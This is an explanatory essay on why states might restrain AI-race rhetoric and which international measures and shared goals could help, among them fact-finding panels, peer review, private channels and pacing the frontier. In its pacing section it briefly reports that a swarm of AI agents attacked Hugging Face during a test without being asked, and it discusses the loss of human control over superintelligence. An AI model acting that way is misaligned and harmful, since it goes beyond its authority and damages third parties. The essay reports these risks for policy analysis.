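# Discouraging AI-race rhetoric among states and building a common goal for AI development

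## What race rhetoric is and why states might restrain it

Governments increasingly describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between countries. In 2017 Russian President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and the Chinese government published a plan to build a "first-mover advantage" in the field. The Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) opened *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperation, with both quotations. American officials have since used similar language. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In September 2026 President Donald Trump said "WHOEVER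 WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, interpret such statements as signs that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States.

Race rhetoric is public language that presents AI development as a contest between states, with a winner and losers. Race framing uses the same picture to define a policy problem, in strategies and laws as well as in speeches. League tables are one example, because a ministry can organise its work around a ranking without anyone giving a speech about winning. Several organisations rank countries by their "readiness" or "capacity" for AI, and the London policy institute Chatham House found that many governments had made rising in the rankings a policy goal. The scores are rough. The index from the consultancy Oxford Insights rests on ten indicators, seven of them borrowed from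 other indexes, and gives the existence of a national AI strategy the same weight as the rate of internet use.

### Rhetoric, intention and racing

A government can talk of a race without intending to win one. Race intention is a government's actual aim of reaching decisive AI superiority first. Racing is moving faster or cutting safeguards to get ahead of a rival, whether or not officials talk of a race in public.

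A state can use race rhetoric, intend to dominate, or race in practice without doing the other two. Suppose a science minister, to persuade the treasury, tells parliament that the country must win the AI race. Her cabinet has no plan to dominate anyone, and the national laboratories keep testing at their usual pace, so this is only rhetoric. A second government has only the intention if its leaders have privately resolved to reach decisive superiority before anyone else but have kept quiet and not yet spent any money. A third government is racing if it lets its developers skip a month of safety tests to release ahead of a foreign competitor, even though it praises cooperation at every summit and wants only to avoid falling behind.

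Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of the company GoodAI worried about this last kind of racing, and noted in their write-up of a workshop on the subject that race dynamics can arise whatever the participants' motives. The wartime atomic bomb project involved intention and racing under near-total secrecy, so a ban on boasting would have changed nothing. According to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), concern about a possible catastrophe lasted until the Trinity test of 1945, and the Americans went ahead partly because they feared a German bomb.

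Writers define racing in different ways. In *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), racing involves a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. Under that definition, a country that doubles its spending on data centres to get ahead of a rival is not racing if it keeps every test in place, though it would be under a broader definition that counts any attempt to get ahead. Whether states are in an AI race at all is also disputed. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the answer depends on how decisive a weapon AI turns out to be and on whether the rivalry resembles the Second World War or the Cold War.

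### The argument of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh

The debate over race rhetoric goes back to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a conference paper that Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge wrote in November 2017 (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). They had noticed that people were talking more about a race for strategic advantage in AI, sometimes in a military context but often outside one. They thought this talk reflected real shifts in strategy, since industrial research groups were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and states such as China had announced ambitions for global leadership. Their lasting contribution was to assess the risks of the narrative separately from the risks of an actual race. The paper shared the best paper award at the 2018 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

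They warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance, and of a higher risk of conflict. A close competitor is an obvious reason to cut corners, but it is less obvious why a story about a competitor should have the same effect. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a review of ethical guidelines for AI, Hagendorff (2019) argued that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely and reduces cooperation and dialogue between research groups and companies. He argued that once people see AI research as fierce competition, they come to regard ethical reflection as an impediment and drop it.

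According to Chatham House, if everybody assumes that AI development is a race, governments have little room to ask whether winning it in this particular way would be good for anyone, and officials in a hurry may side-step ethical principles or keep them only as a means of getting ahead. Race rhetoric also harms relations between peoples. McInerney argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that the American narrative of an arms race with China is deeply racialised, which earlier critics had mostly overlooked.

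An actual race brings further dangers. In his 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed risks to safety, to the fair deployment of AI's benefits, and to the sharing of expertise, as well as international tension. He also asked what happens if somebody wins, a question that race rhetoric tends to leave out. Rendall and colleagues have since described the dangers to states in more detail. A country that races may lose. It may also start a war, because AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis and because a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead has a motive to strike first. Taiwan, the source of much of the world's supply of advanced chips, is the obvious flashpoint. They concede several points against the risk of war: superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) is still theoretical, policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to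 picture either nuclear power attacking the other over what looks like harmless research. The third danger, the loss of human control over superintelligence, affects winner and loser alike.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh explored what the research community could do about these risks, and briefly considered other ways to frame the rush towards powerful AI that would foster collaboration and responsible progress. Ó hÉigeartaigh later listed areas to work on immediately, starting with rhetoric, followed by cooperation, models for sharing and openness, global engagement, and the study of precedents. His ideal was a safe, controlled, globally cooperative venture whose benefits people everywhere could expect to share. He left open what would be "good enough" short of that.

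The 2018 paper argues that race language could plausibly cause harm, but it does not measure how that language affects budgets or testing. Its advice is for researchers and does not settle what governments or the United Nations could do. McInerney records that talk of a US-China AI arms race grew more prominent in the years after the paper's warning.

### How words could become conduct

The usual explanation of how talk between states turns into action starts from the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Brown, in the Temple University journal *MUNDI*, quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 formulation that "policies which increase one state's security tend to decrease that of others". No authority above states protects them, and no state can be certain what the others want. So a build-up that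 one government regards as defensive looks threatening from abroad, the neighbour builds up too, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis called this cycle the spiral model, and it can occur even when both states want only to be secure.

Race rhetoric affects how governments judge each other's intentions, which AI makes unusually hard. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts can count planes and missiles but cannot count AI in the same way, and that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. Public statements therefore carry more weight than they would in a contest over tanks. For example, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the American alarm that followed China's 2017 AI plan. American rhetoric could alarm China in the same way. According to Palladium's *The AI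 Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (August 2024), us-versus-them language helps AI companies win government support at home, but if Beijing takes the threat of Western domination seriously, it has a reason to join an arms race.

A more pessimistic estimate of the rival then affects decisions about budgets, secrecy and safety testing. A finance ministry that resisted a large AI programme may agree to fund it once foreign leaders announce that they mean to win. Officials who think they are in a race have reason to restrict publication and close laboratories to foreign visitors, which deprives the other side of evidence that might have calmed it and makes its next estimate more pessimistic still. Checking a system before use takes developers time and money, and a government that believes its lead is small will be tempted to shorten the tests, because each month of testing reduces that lead by a month.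 A Hoover Institution paper on China's military AI raised the concern that mistrust and misperception worsen the dilemma between Washington and Beijing and could lead to compromises on the safety of military systems.

The fear does not have to be accurate for any of this to happen. In the late 1950s, American policymakers came to believe that the Soviet Union was outpacing them, but the "missile gap" turned out not to exist. *A Race to Extinction*, published in Harvard International Review, uses this episode to make the point about AI. Essays published in June 2026 by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge attribute the race framing's power more to its capacity to become self-fulfilling than to its accuracy.

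Race rhetoric can also affect conduct in the speaker's own country. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI firms in the United States and China use the idea of an arms race to argue against regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and to spare developers "European-style regulations". If that argument succeeds, the speaker's own country gives up safeguards, even if the rival government never hears it.

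Race rhetoric may have little effect on foreign governments, however. A speech may carry no penalty and commit the speaker to nothing, so foreign analysts may give it less weight than chip purchases, export controls and budgets. There is also a more basic disagreement about whether a rival's choice to race depends on what the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing by one side makes the other more likely to race. If they are right, the rival's decision is still open and a careless statement could change it. Rendall and colleagues think this roughly describes the current situation, since China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. On the opposing view, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so provocative language can do little extra harm. Formal models of the problem depend heavily on which of these views the modeller adopts.

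Governments also have reasons to keep talking about a race. Competition can drive innovation, as Ó hÉigeartaigh himself allowed, and pointing to an external rival is a dependable way to win funding from a legislature. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could improve strategic stability. Contributors to that collection disagree on whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the competitive rush towards it is riskier, and anyone who fears the ambiguity has reason to shorten it. This argument supports faster development, but a government that fully accepted it would still gain nothing by telling a nervous rival that it intended to win.

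### Coordination bodies and common goals

A government that softens its language alone takes a small political risk at home and cannot be sure of anything in return. This is the ordinary reason for doing such things together. A coordination body is any standing or recurring international forum through which states align AI policy. Chatham House, in an essay on responsible AI, calls for global processes that reconcile competing interests and agree priorities, and several kinds of forum could host them:

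- organs and agencies of the United Nations, such as the General Assembly and the International Telecommunication Union;
- the recurring AI summits, which bring governments together with companies and researchers;
- smaller groupings of states, such as the G7 and the G20;
- bilateral dialogues, above all between the United States and China.

These forums differ in who takes part and in whether participants can be held to what they say there. Most can recommend, convene and publish, but cannot compel a major state to act.

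A common goal is an aim for AI development that rival states publicly accept as their own and that each can advance only with the others' help or restraint. The second condition is harder to meet. Every delegation endorses "AI for good", but a country can build medical software without its rivals, so the slogan gives none of them a reason to hold back. Safety is a better candidate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) treats it as a possible public good, which in economics means something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can benefit from without reducing the benefit to others. If a system that escapes control in one country can do damage in all of them, neither the United States nor China can protect itself through its own caution alone.

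### Two questions and the evidence for each

It is easier to test whether coordination bodies can discourage race rhetoric than whether they can change the intentions behind it, because only the rhetoric can be observed directly. Evidence would suggest that a body had discouraged rhetoric if leaders' language changed after it acted, changed more among participants than among comparable states outside, and changed in speeches to voters as well as in communiqués. The evidence would be against such an effect if leaders softened their language only at summits, or if a change of government would explain the shift equally well. For intentions, the best substitute for direct observation is a costly signal, an act that a state would be unwilling to take if it were insincere, such as delaying a valuable system or admitting foreign inspectors. If race talk faded while spending, secrecy and testing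 times stayed the same, the body would have changed only what states say. Experiments could help answer the prior question of whether hostile or friendly statements from abroad affect people's willingness to race at all.

States sign many agreements, so a signature is weak evidence that rivals will keep to a common goal for AI development. Better evidence would include resources that each side commits and would lose if the other defected, and cooperation that survives a dispute over trade or Taiwan. A theoretical result that restraint is stable under conditions the two powers plausibly meet would also help, though a model cannot show that they meet them. It would count against the idea if each government interpreted the goal to suit itself, or if past partners had abandoned cooperation as soon as one of them thought it was ahead.

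## Measures an international body could use against race rhetoric

In January 2018 the Prague company GoodAI opened a competition for ways to avoid the pitfalls of an AI race, with $15,000 in prizes. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, the competition drew 194 registrants from 41 countries and 59 entries. The judges scored entries from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, integrity, novelty and acceptance, which included how likely the actors involved were to publicly pledge themselves to the idea. Six entries shared the prize money. They ranged from a classification of global solutions to the AI safety problem, by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, to a guild for AI engineers, by Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho. GoodAI's founder, Rosa (2018), reported in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that the judges had found no complete solution among them.

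GoodAI's competition dealt more with racing than with rhetoric. GoodAI asked entrants about developers who neglect safety to move faster, and about a technology that benefits only a few people. Before the competition, Rosa and colleagues had advised against fearmongering about AI, but only because frightened governments might overregulate it. Later critics examined the language of the race itself. McInerney made recommendations to policymakers and journalists, and Cambridge University's AI and Geopolitics Project published the essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026). Both wrote mainly for governments and commentators, so an international body would have to adapt their advice and borrow methods from arms control, trade and human rights.

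### Agreed formulas and shared vocabulary

Rival leaders can adopt and repeat a shared sentence, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did in 1985 when they stated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". An AI version might be "No country can make itself safe by building advanced AI first." This is an extrapolation from arms control, not a published AI proposal. Diplomats would draft the sentence, leaders would adopt it at a summit or in the General Assembly, and each government would print it in its next AI strategy. An official who later promised to win the AI race would contradict her own head of government, and journalists could ask her to explain why.

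A formula of this kind affects public language first. Signing requires little of a government, so even a government that fully intends to race can sign. Governments that like the slogan would probably also try to dilute the text until it no longer conflicted with promises to win. Voluntary wording can still spread. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) points to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which were non-binding in 2019. By 2024, the G20 had endorsed them as a baseline and national strategies referred to them. However, those principles did not require politicians to stop promising voters that their country would win the AI race.

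A shared vocabulary is meant to stop one side from misreading the other. *Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes a US-China dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, because the two countries approach the subject with different concepts. Experts from each side could list the terms that worry them, explain their own usage, and publish a bilingual glossary that gives both definitions wherever they differ. "Leadership" would be a good term to start with, because both governments could announce that they intend to lead and mean different things. According to Turobov, Washington measures AI leadership by computing scale, market value and the test scores of the most advanced models, whereas Beijing looks at how deeply AI has entered public services and the wider economy.

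Writing a glossary takes some expert time and a little candour. It helps only if the governments disagree about what words mean. If both turn out to mean military superiority, the glossary will confirm each government's fears.

The Cambridge essayists also suggest replacements for the arms-race metaphor, but they disagree on which to use. Verity Harding, who directs the project and used to run policy at the AI company DeepMind, urges policymakers to think of the Space Race, which in her view shows how diplomacy can turn rivalry into a framework of rules. Computer Weekly also reports that Martha Lane Fox prefers aviation, where rigorous testing and shared vigilance have made flying the safest way to travel. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, France's envoys for the Paris AI summit, reject race language altogether and want policy to concentrate on real-world outcomes, according to the Bennett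 School of Public Policy. Harding's choice is awkward because McInerney lists the space race among the historical comparisons that give the arms-race story its power, and most people remember it as a contest with a winner. Delegates might get further with a text that describes AI programmes without metaphors.

### Guidance for officials and journalists

In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney asks policymakers, journalists and media organisations to question whether "arms race" is an appropriate, useful or necessary term. She also asks them to avoid language that presents the United States and China as irreconcilable civilisations, and to take care not to treat Chinese people, in China or abroad, as extensions of the Chinese government.

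She considers it necessary to criticise abuses such as the Chinese state's violence against Uyghurs, but wants writers to explain them by political and economic incentives and racial ideologies rather than inherent culture. One commentator she quotes attributed China's supposed advantage in AI to Confucius and to the "docility" of Chinese citizens. An editor who followed her advice would cut that explanation and ask which laws give the state access to which data.

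UNESCO would be a plausible candidate for this work, although McInerney does not assign it to an international body. Its staff could draft a short guide with examples of this kind, test it with editors and government speechwriters from several countries, and offer it to ministries and newsrooms for voluntary use. The guide would aim to change public language, and beliefs about the rival might slowly follow if readers saw fewer stories about a clash of civilisations. It would cost a state almost nothing, but individual politicians would have to give up some effective rhetoric.

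Such guidance may persuade journalists more easily than leaders. In 2015 the World Health Organization advised against naming diseases after places, and in 2020 it followed that advice in choosing the name Covid-19. Most newspapers adopted the name, but President Trump kept saying "Chinese virus". Some journalists already have doubts about race rhetoric. In *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (Khalili, 2026), a WIRED interview with Harding, the interviewer concedes that his own magazine prints reports of an AI arms race. Officials can also comply with a guide's wording by replacing "race" with "dominance", which frightens foreign readers just as much.

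Guidance against race rhetoric may be worthwhile even if it never affects a rival government, because more careful language could reduce suspicion of people at home. McInerney connects the rhetoric to the US Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018, a campaign against economic espionage in which, according to MIT Technology Review, 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

### Independent fact-finding

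An international panel of scientists could assess claims that few listeners can verify themselves, such as a minister's announcement that a rival is two years ahead. The panel would restate the claim so that evidence can settle it, collect test results and data on computing capacity, and publish an estimate with its margin of error, preferably within weeks. The UN's scientific panel on AI could do this work. The purpose is to correct mistaken beliefs about a rival, which would have been valuable in the case of the American "missile gap". McInerney cites Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who concluded from nuclear history that policymakers should examine new claims of a race dispassionately.

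A model from RAND, an American research organisation, gives some theoretical support for using public reports. It treats the choice to accelerate AGI as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of arriving first and the perceived risks. In the model, incentives favour acceleration until states have coordination mechanisms based on common knowledge of the global risks. Common knowledge means that each side knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Secret briefings cannot produce it because neither government sees what the other has read, whereas both can see the same public report. However, RAND's argument concerns knowledge of the dangers, so applying it to claims about who is ahead is an inference.

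*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (Aldana 2018), which won one of GoodAI's top prizes, argues that whether the United States and China cooperate depends on the benefits and harms they perceive in AI development. If so, a fact-finding panel that corrected exaggerated estimates of the benefits could make cooperation more likely. But Aldana also assumes that each state has perfect information about the other's preferences and behaviour, which rules out some of the misperceptions such a panel would correct.

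This measure would be hard to comply with because companies and armed forces hold the best evidence, including results from unreleased models, and would have to show some of it to foreigners. Without that access, a panel could only summarise what the public already knew.

The body's members would also have to decide what "ahead" means. The United States and China measure leadership differently, so a single ranking would not settle which country leads, and governments might compete to rise in it. Separate findings on chips, models and the use of AI would be safer. Even accurate findings could add to the pressure to race, since a nervous government may have more reason to hurry after a report that a rival is one month behind than after a rumour.

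### Peer review of national AI strategies

An international body could have states review each other's AI strategies for race framing. A state would submit its strategy, and two or three others would study it, question the officials who wrote it, and publish recommendations that the state could accept or decline. A year or two later, the reviewers would ask what had changed. Governments already question one another about human rights in the UN's Universal Periodic Review, and members of the World Trade Organization do something similar with trade policy. Applying such reviews to race framing is an inference from those fields, not a published AI proposal.

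Reviewers from very different political systems need a way to compare strategies, and Turobov offers one. His group analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over a decade and found them converging on similar priorities, including algorithmic accountability, data protection and workforce adaptation, though their methods varied. On transparency, for instance, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on human officials to authorise decisions, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local terms. Turobov calls these arrangements functionally equivalent because each lets people examine and contest the decision. A reviewer using this approach would ask what a safeguard achieves rather than whether it copies her own country's law.

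Documents are weaker evidence of durable convergence than Turobov suggests. They show that officials in different forums write down similar aims, which is useful to a reviewer looking for common ground, but not that governments act on those aims when a rival seems to be pulling ahead.

Middle powers have the clearest motive to set up a review. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle argues that the arms-race metaphor harms them by making national interest look like a choice between Washington and Beijing. Harding calls for a coalition of these countries and names Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom as possible members. She wants it for leverage and scale, but its members could also review one another's strategies and invite the two largest powers to join.

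A state that submits to review spends staff time and risks embarrassment. The process would mainly change how ministries write their strategies, though the questioning might also correct some beliefs in other countries. It could fail if friendly governments merely praised each other's documents, or if rivals used the sessions to criticize each other for political advantage. If the United States and China stayed away, the reviewers would never examine the two most important strategies.

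### Benefits tied to commitments

An international body could also reward states that publicly renounce the aim of decisive superiority by giving them access to a shared testing laboratory, pooled computing power or safety research. It could withdraw access from any state that broke its pledge. No published proposal ties benefits to statements in this way, though the closest ones tie them to conduct.

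*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact between a technological leader and a laggard. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. Under some conditions the pact is self-enforcing, meaning each side does better by keeping it than breaking it. When the rewards for technological leadership are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within certain limits.

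The size of the reward makes racing hard to deter. Worley's *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, a runner-up in the GoodAI competition, gives an example with two companies. Each must spend $1 trillion to develop AGI, and the market is worth $4 trillion. The first to succeed takes the whole market and makes $3 trillion, while the other loses $1 trillion. If they tie, each makes $1 trillion. If one company cooperates, its rival makes $3 trillion by secretly racing and $1 trillion by cooperating too. If the first company races, its rival makes $1 trillion by racing and loses $1 trillion by cooperating. Racing is worth $2 trillion more in either case, so Worley concludes that penalties must exceed that sum. In this example, two companies that both race earn as much as two that both cooperate, so the case for cooperation depends entirely on the danger that unsafe AGI poses to everybody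 else.

Worley suggests that an industry body could change the incentives through inspections, contractual fines, public criticism, shared discoveries and the forced shutdown of systems that a company built without cooperating. He acknowledges that this may not be enough if militaries are racing too, and that the body would then need an intergovernmental partner such as the UN.

His figures are invented, but they indicate how much a benefit would have to outweigh. Access to a laboratory might attract a country with no large AI industry, but it would hardly sway a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power. Rewarding words alone also encourages insincere statements. The body would do better to reward a statement together with something it can check, such as a published testing period that developers actually observe. That might change conduct, and testing that delayed a valuable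 system would also be a costly signal.

### Private channels for alarming statements

An international body could give governments a private way to ask about each other's statements, since a leader questioned in public about a boast tends to repeat it. Each state would name a contact. A government alarmed by a speech or a strategy would send a short query through the body's secretariat, asking what a phrase meant and whether any order or budget accompanied it. The other government would reply within a few days, and neither would publish the exchange.

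Xiao proposes communication mechanisms for AI incidents, especially those whose cause is uncertain, and cites the hotlines of the Cold War as an example. She argues that a malfunctioning system can look like a deliberate attack when trust is low and events move quickly. The US government announced a similar incident channel in September 2026 after talks with China. States could also use such a channel to clarify political statements, since a foreign analyst may find it as hard to distinguish a campaign boast from a plan as to distinguish a fault from an attack. That use is an inference from Xiao's proposal. She also recommends joint or parallel exercises in which officials work through imagined failures and misunderstandings, and organisers could easily include a speech among the triggers.

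Private channels are meant to change what governments believe about their rivals, and they leave public rhetoric unchanged. They require few resources, and leaders can use them to explain themselves without appearing to retreat. However, a dishonest government can send a reassuring reply as easily as an honest one. Leaks would discourage frank answers, and governments often suspend contacts during disputes, when they need them most.

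### A worked example

Suppose a country called Tarvia publishes an AI strategy. In the foreword, its prime minister promises "unchallenged dominance in AI by 2032" and warns that the neighbouring country, Lorne, is eighteen months ahead. But most of the $6 billion budget goes to hospitals, schools and a national computing centre. An annex contains a plan to "streamline" safety testing. Both countries belong to a review body with twenty members.

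In the first week, the body's staff sort the text into promises, factual claims and spending plans. They make no public comment, since a rebuke would force the prime minister to defend the word "dominance". Lorne's government, alarmed, asks through the private channel whether the word refers to exports or to military power. Tarvia's foreign ministry replies that the industry ministry wrote the foreword to get the budget through parliament and meant exports. Lorne's officials cannot verify this, but they find it consistent with the budget.

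By the sixth week the fact-finders have examined the claim of an eighteen-month gap. They report that Lorne's best model is about four months ahead of Tarvia's on standard tests, that Tarvian hospitals use more AI than Lorne's do, and that no measure they tried shows a gap of eighteen months. Tarvian newspapers cover the report for a day, and one columnist points out that a four-month gap still leaves Tarvia behind.

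In the fourth month, reviewers from three countries, one of them Lorne, question the Tarvian officials who wrote the strategy. Lorne's reviewer wants to talk about dominance, but her two colleagues spend most of the session on the annex and learn that the ministry plans to cut pre-release testing from ninety days to thirty. The reviewers recommend replacing "unchallenged dominance" with "a strong export industry" and ask Tarvia to keep the ninety days. The body also offers the use of a shared laboratory to any member that publishes a testing period and keeps to it.

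Tarvia's government accepts the laboratory and keeps the ninety-day safety testing period. It does not change the foreword, and a week later the prime minister promises dominance again at a rally. The body has not changed public language, but it has preserved two months of safety testing, and Lorne's defence planners can now compare the speech with a budget, an explanation and a testing record.

Suppose instead that Tarvia's leaders do intend to dominate and are funding a secret military laboratory. They would give the same reply about exports and keep the ninety days in every civilian laboratory that reviewers could visit. They might even delete "unchallenged dominance" to calm Lorne while the secret work continued. The review would then do harm by falsely reassuring Lorne. In his own proposal, Worley raised a similar worry that a regulatory body might make it seem that people were doing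 more safety work than they were.

### The objection from open debate

A legislator who warns that a foreign army is ahead in AI may be right. If an international office can label her warning race rhetoric, her government could use the label to justify ignoring her, and a more repressive government could use it to justify prosecuting her. Earlier attempts to limit hostile speech between states raised the same concern. Elected governments would also find it harder to comply, because they cannot stop an opposition candidate or a columnist from using a phrase, whereas a state that controls its press can remove it from every newspaper within a day.

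The body would avoid much of this danger if it examined only what governments publish or say officially and had no power to punish. Its fact-finding reports would add evidence without removing the original claim. Reviewers could recommend different wording, and a government could publicly refuse and explain why. The process would not cover private citizens, journalists or opposition politicians, except through voluntary guidance that editors could ignore.

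Race language can also restrict debate when opponents of regulation invoke China, which Harding calls their "bogeyman". The merits of a safety law are hard to discuss with someone who thinks the discussion itself helps China. Roy Austin of Howard University, another of the Cambridge essayists, fears that viewing AI as an arms race erodes civil rights and undermines democratic values. These concerns are good reasons to answer claims about a race, but they do not justify suppressing those claims.

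Reviewers who only counted hostile phrases would treat states unevenly. A government that controls its media can produce moderate language on demand, so it would be rated above a democracy where people speak more freely. Reviewers would learn more from budgets and testing records.

### The objection from money and attention

Race language also helps to raise money, and some of what that money pays for may be worth having. Transformer describes technology firms that talked of winning through new technology while they secured American defence contracts. Palantir's were worth up to $10 billion, and Scale signed a deal for $249 million in 2022. The firms had an interest in such talk, though this does not prove that it won them the contracts. There is also a public-interest argument for keeping up with new technology. In the Cambridge collection, former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono draws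 on his country's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence when they become complacent about technological change.

The critics reply that race rhetoric directs money and political favour to particular recipients. Harding thinks that talk of an arms race gives the leading AI companies more power because they can present themselves as the only ones able to handle something so new and dangerous. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, finds that race rhetoric is used in debates over competition law, data privacy and government support for AI development. Coyle points out that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, and that the gains depended on complementary investments and useful applications, of which the washing machine was arguably the most important. A country that spends heavily on beating a rival's best model may neglect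 the hospitals and small firms that would put AI to use.

Coyle argues persuasively about where the money should go, but she offers no evidence that legislatures will fund hospital software as readily as efforts to beat China. Sir Lawrence Freedman, the historian of war, argues that domestic pressures can drive such competitions as much as real geopolitical need does, which adds to the difficulty. If politicians aim race rhetoric at their own parliaments, foreign diplomats can offer them little in exchange for dropping it.

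An international body could ask ministers to change how they justify their AI budgets. Coyle wants each country to identify the specific points where it depends on foreign suppliers for chips, data or models, and to plan around them. A minister who told parliament that one foreign company supplied all the country's advanced chips would give it a reason to spend, and would alarm neighbouring countries much less than if she had promised to dominate them.

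## Goals that rival states could share

A government that stops promising to win the AI race still has to explain what its AI budget is for. Researchers, company leaders and diplomats have suggested five aims that rival governments could both announce: keeping AI under human control, slowing work on the most advanced models, using AI for development, building a joint laboratory, and sharing the profits. To serve as a common goal, an aim must also depend on the other side's help or restraint, and each government must still find it worth keeping if its rival seems ready to leave.

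### Keeping AI under human control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose enforceable international agreements on what safe AGI development requires. A modest version would oblige developers to test their systems and monitor dangerous capabilities, without limiting how powerful the systems become. If states judged the risks too high, they could agree that nobody should build AGI for the time being. Rivals could also work together on safety techniques, misuse prevention, and ways to check each other's compliance.

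Each state would give up some secrecy and the freedom to release a system as soon as it worked. Under a ban, everyone would also have to wait for whatever medicines and economic growth AGI might bring, and the United States would lose much of the value of its technological lead.

Inspectors could monitor the large computing clusters that the most advanced models still depend on, because a building full of chips is hard to hide. This would get harder if better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips. Inspections can also expose commercial or military secrets, so researchers are looking for ways to check whether a state complies while revealing very little else.

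A government would have reason to leave an agreement if it thought the danger was exaggerated or believed it was a few months from decisive superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that penalties would therefore have to be very strong and might have to follow even small violations. They found few concrete proposals for such penalties but mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Between the United States and China, sanctions on that scale would also hurt the state that imposed them.

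### A slower pace at the frontier

People in the industry call this goal "pacing the frontier", where the frontier is the most advanced models at any given time. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, pacing concerns when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified capability level.

The phrase spread through *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies eventually signed, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. OpenAI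 and Anthropic welcomed the idea in statements to CNN, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

The letter asks for a way to slow AI development. As Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, its signatories did not ask anyone to change the pace now, and some of them doubt that anyone should ever slow down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter is therefore good evidence that staff at rival companies want the option to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they share a goal.

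Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and he wrote in September that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models. Two things had persuaded him. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in this order:

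- Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

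He does not want companies to stop training models. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes what a company might do instead. Governments would define the point at which automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. Past that point, they would give companies incentives to move people and computing power out of the riskiest research and into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and his colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

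Evaluators inside a company could see whether its staff had moved from one kind of work to another. They would have more trouble telling whether the frontier as a whole had slowed because, as Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, nobody can measure it. A limit on the chips a developer may use for training would be easier to check than a limit on capability. The American and Chinese governments would each have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by the other country's companies, so an agreement between them would probably need mixed teams.

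Both countries would get new products and weapons later than they could have. The leader would risk part of its lead, and the country behind would give up a chance to overtake it. Either could gain by quietly leaving, because it would get a month's head start for every month the other side kept its promise.

### AI for development

In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data, models and training. Rich states would pay for most of it. Capacity building of this kind is an easy goal to endorse in a UN text because no government would have to delay a model or open a laboratory to foreigners.

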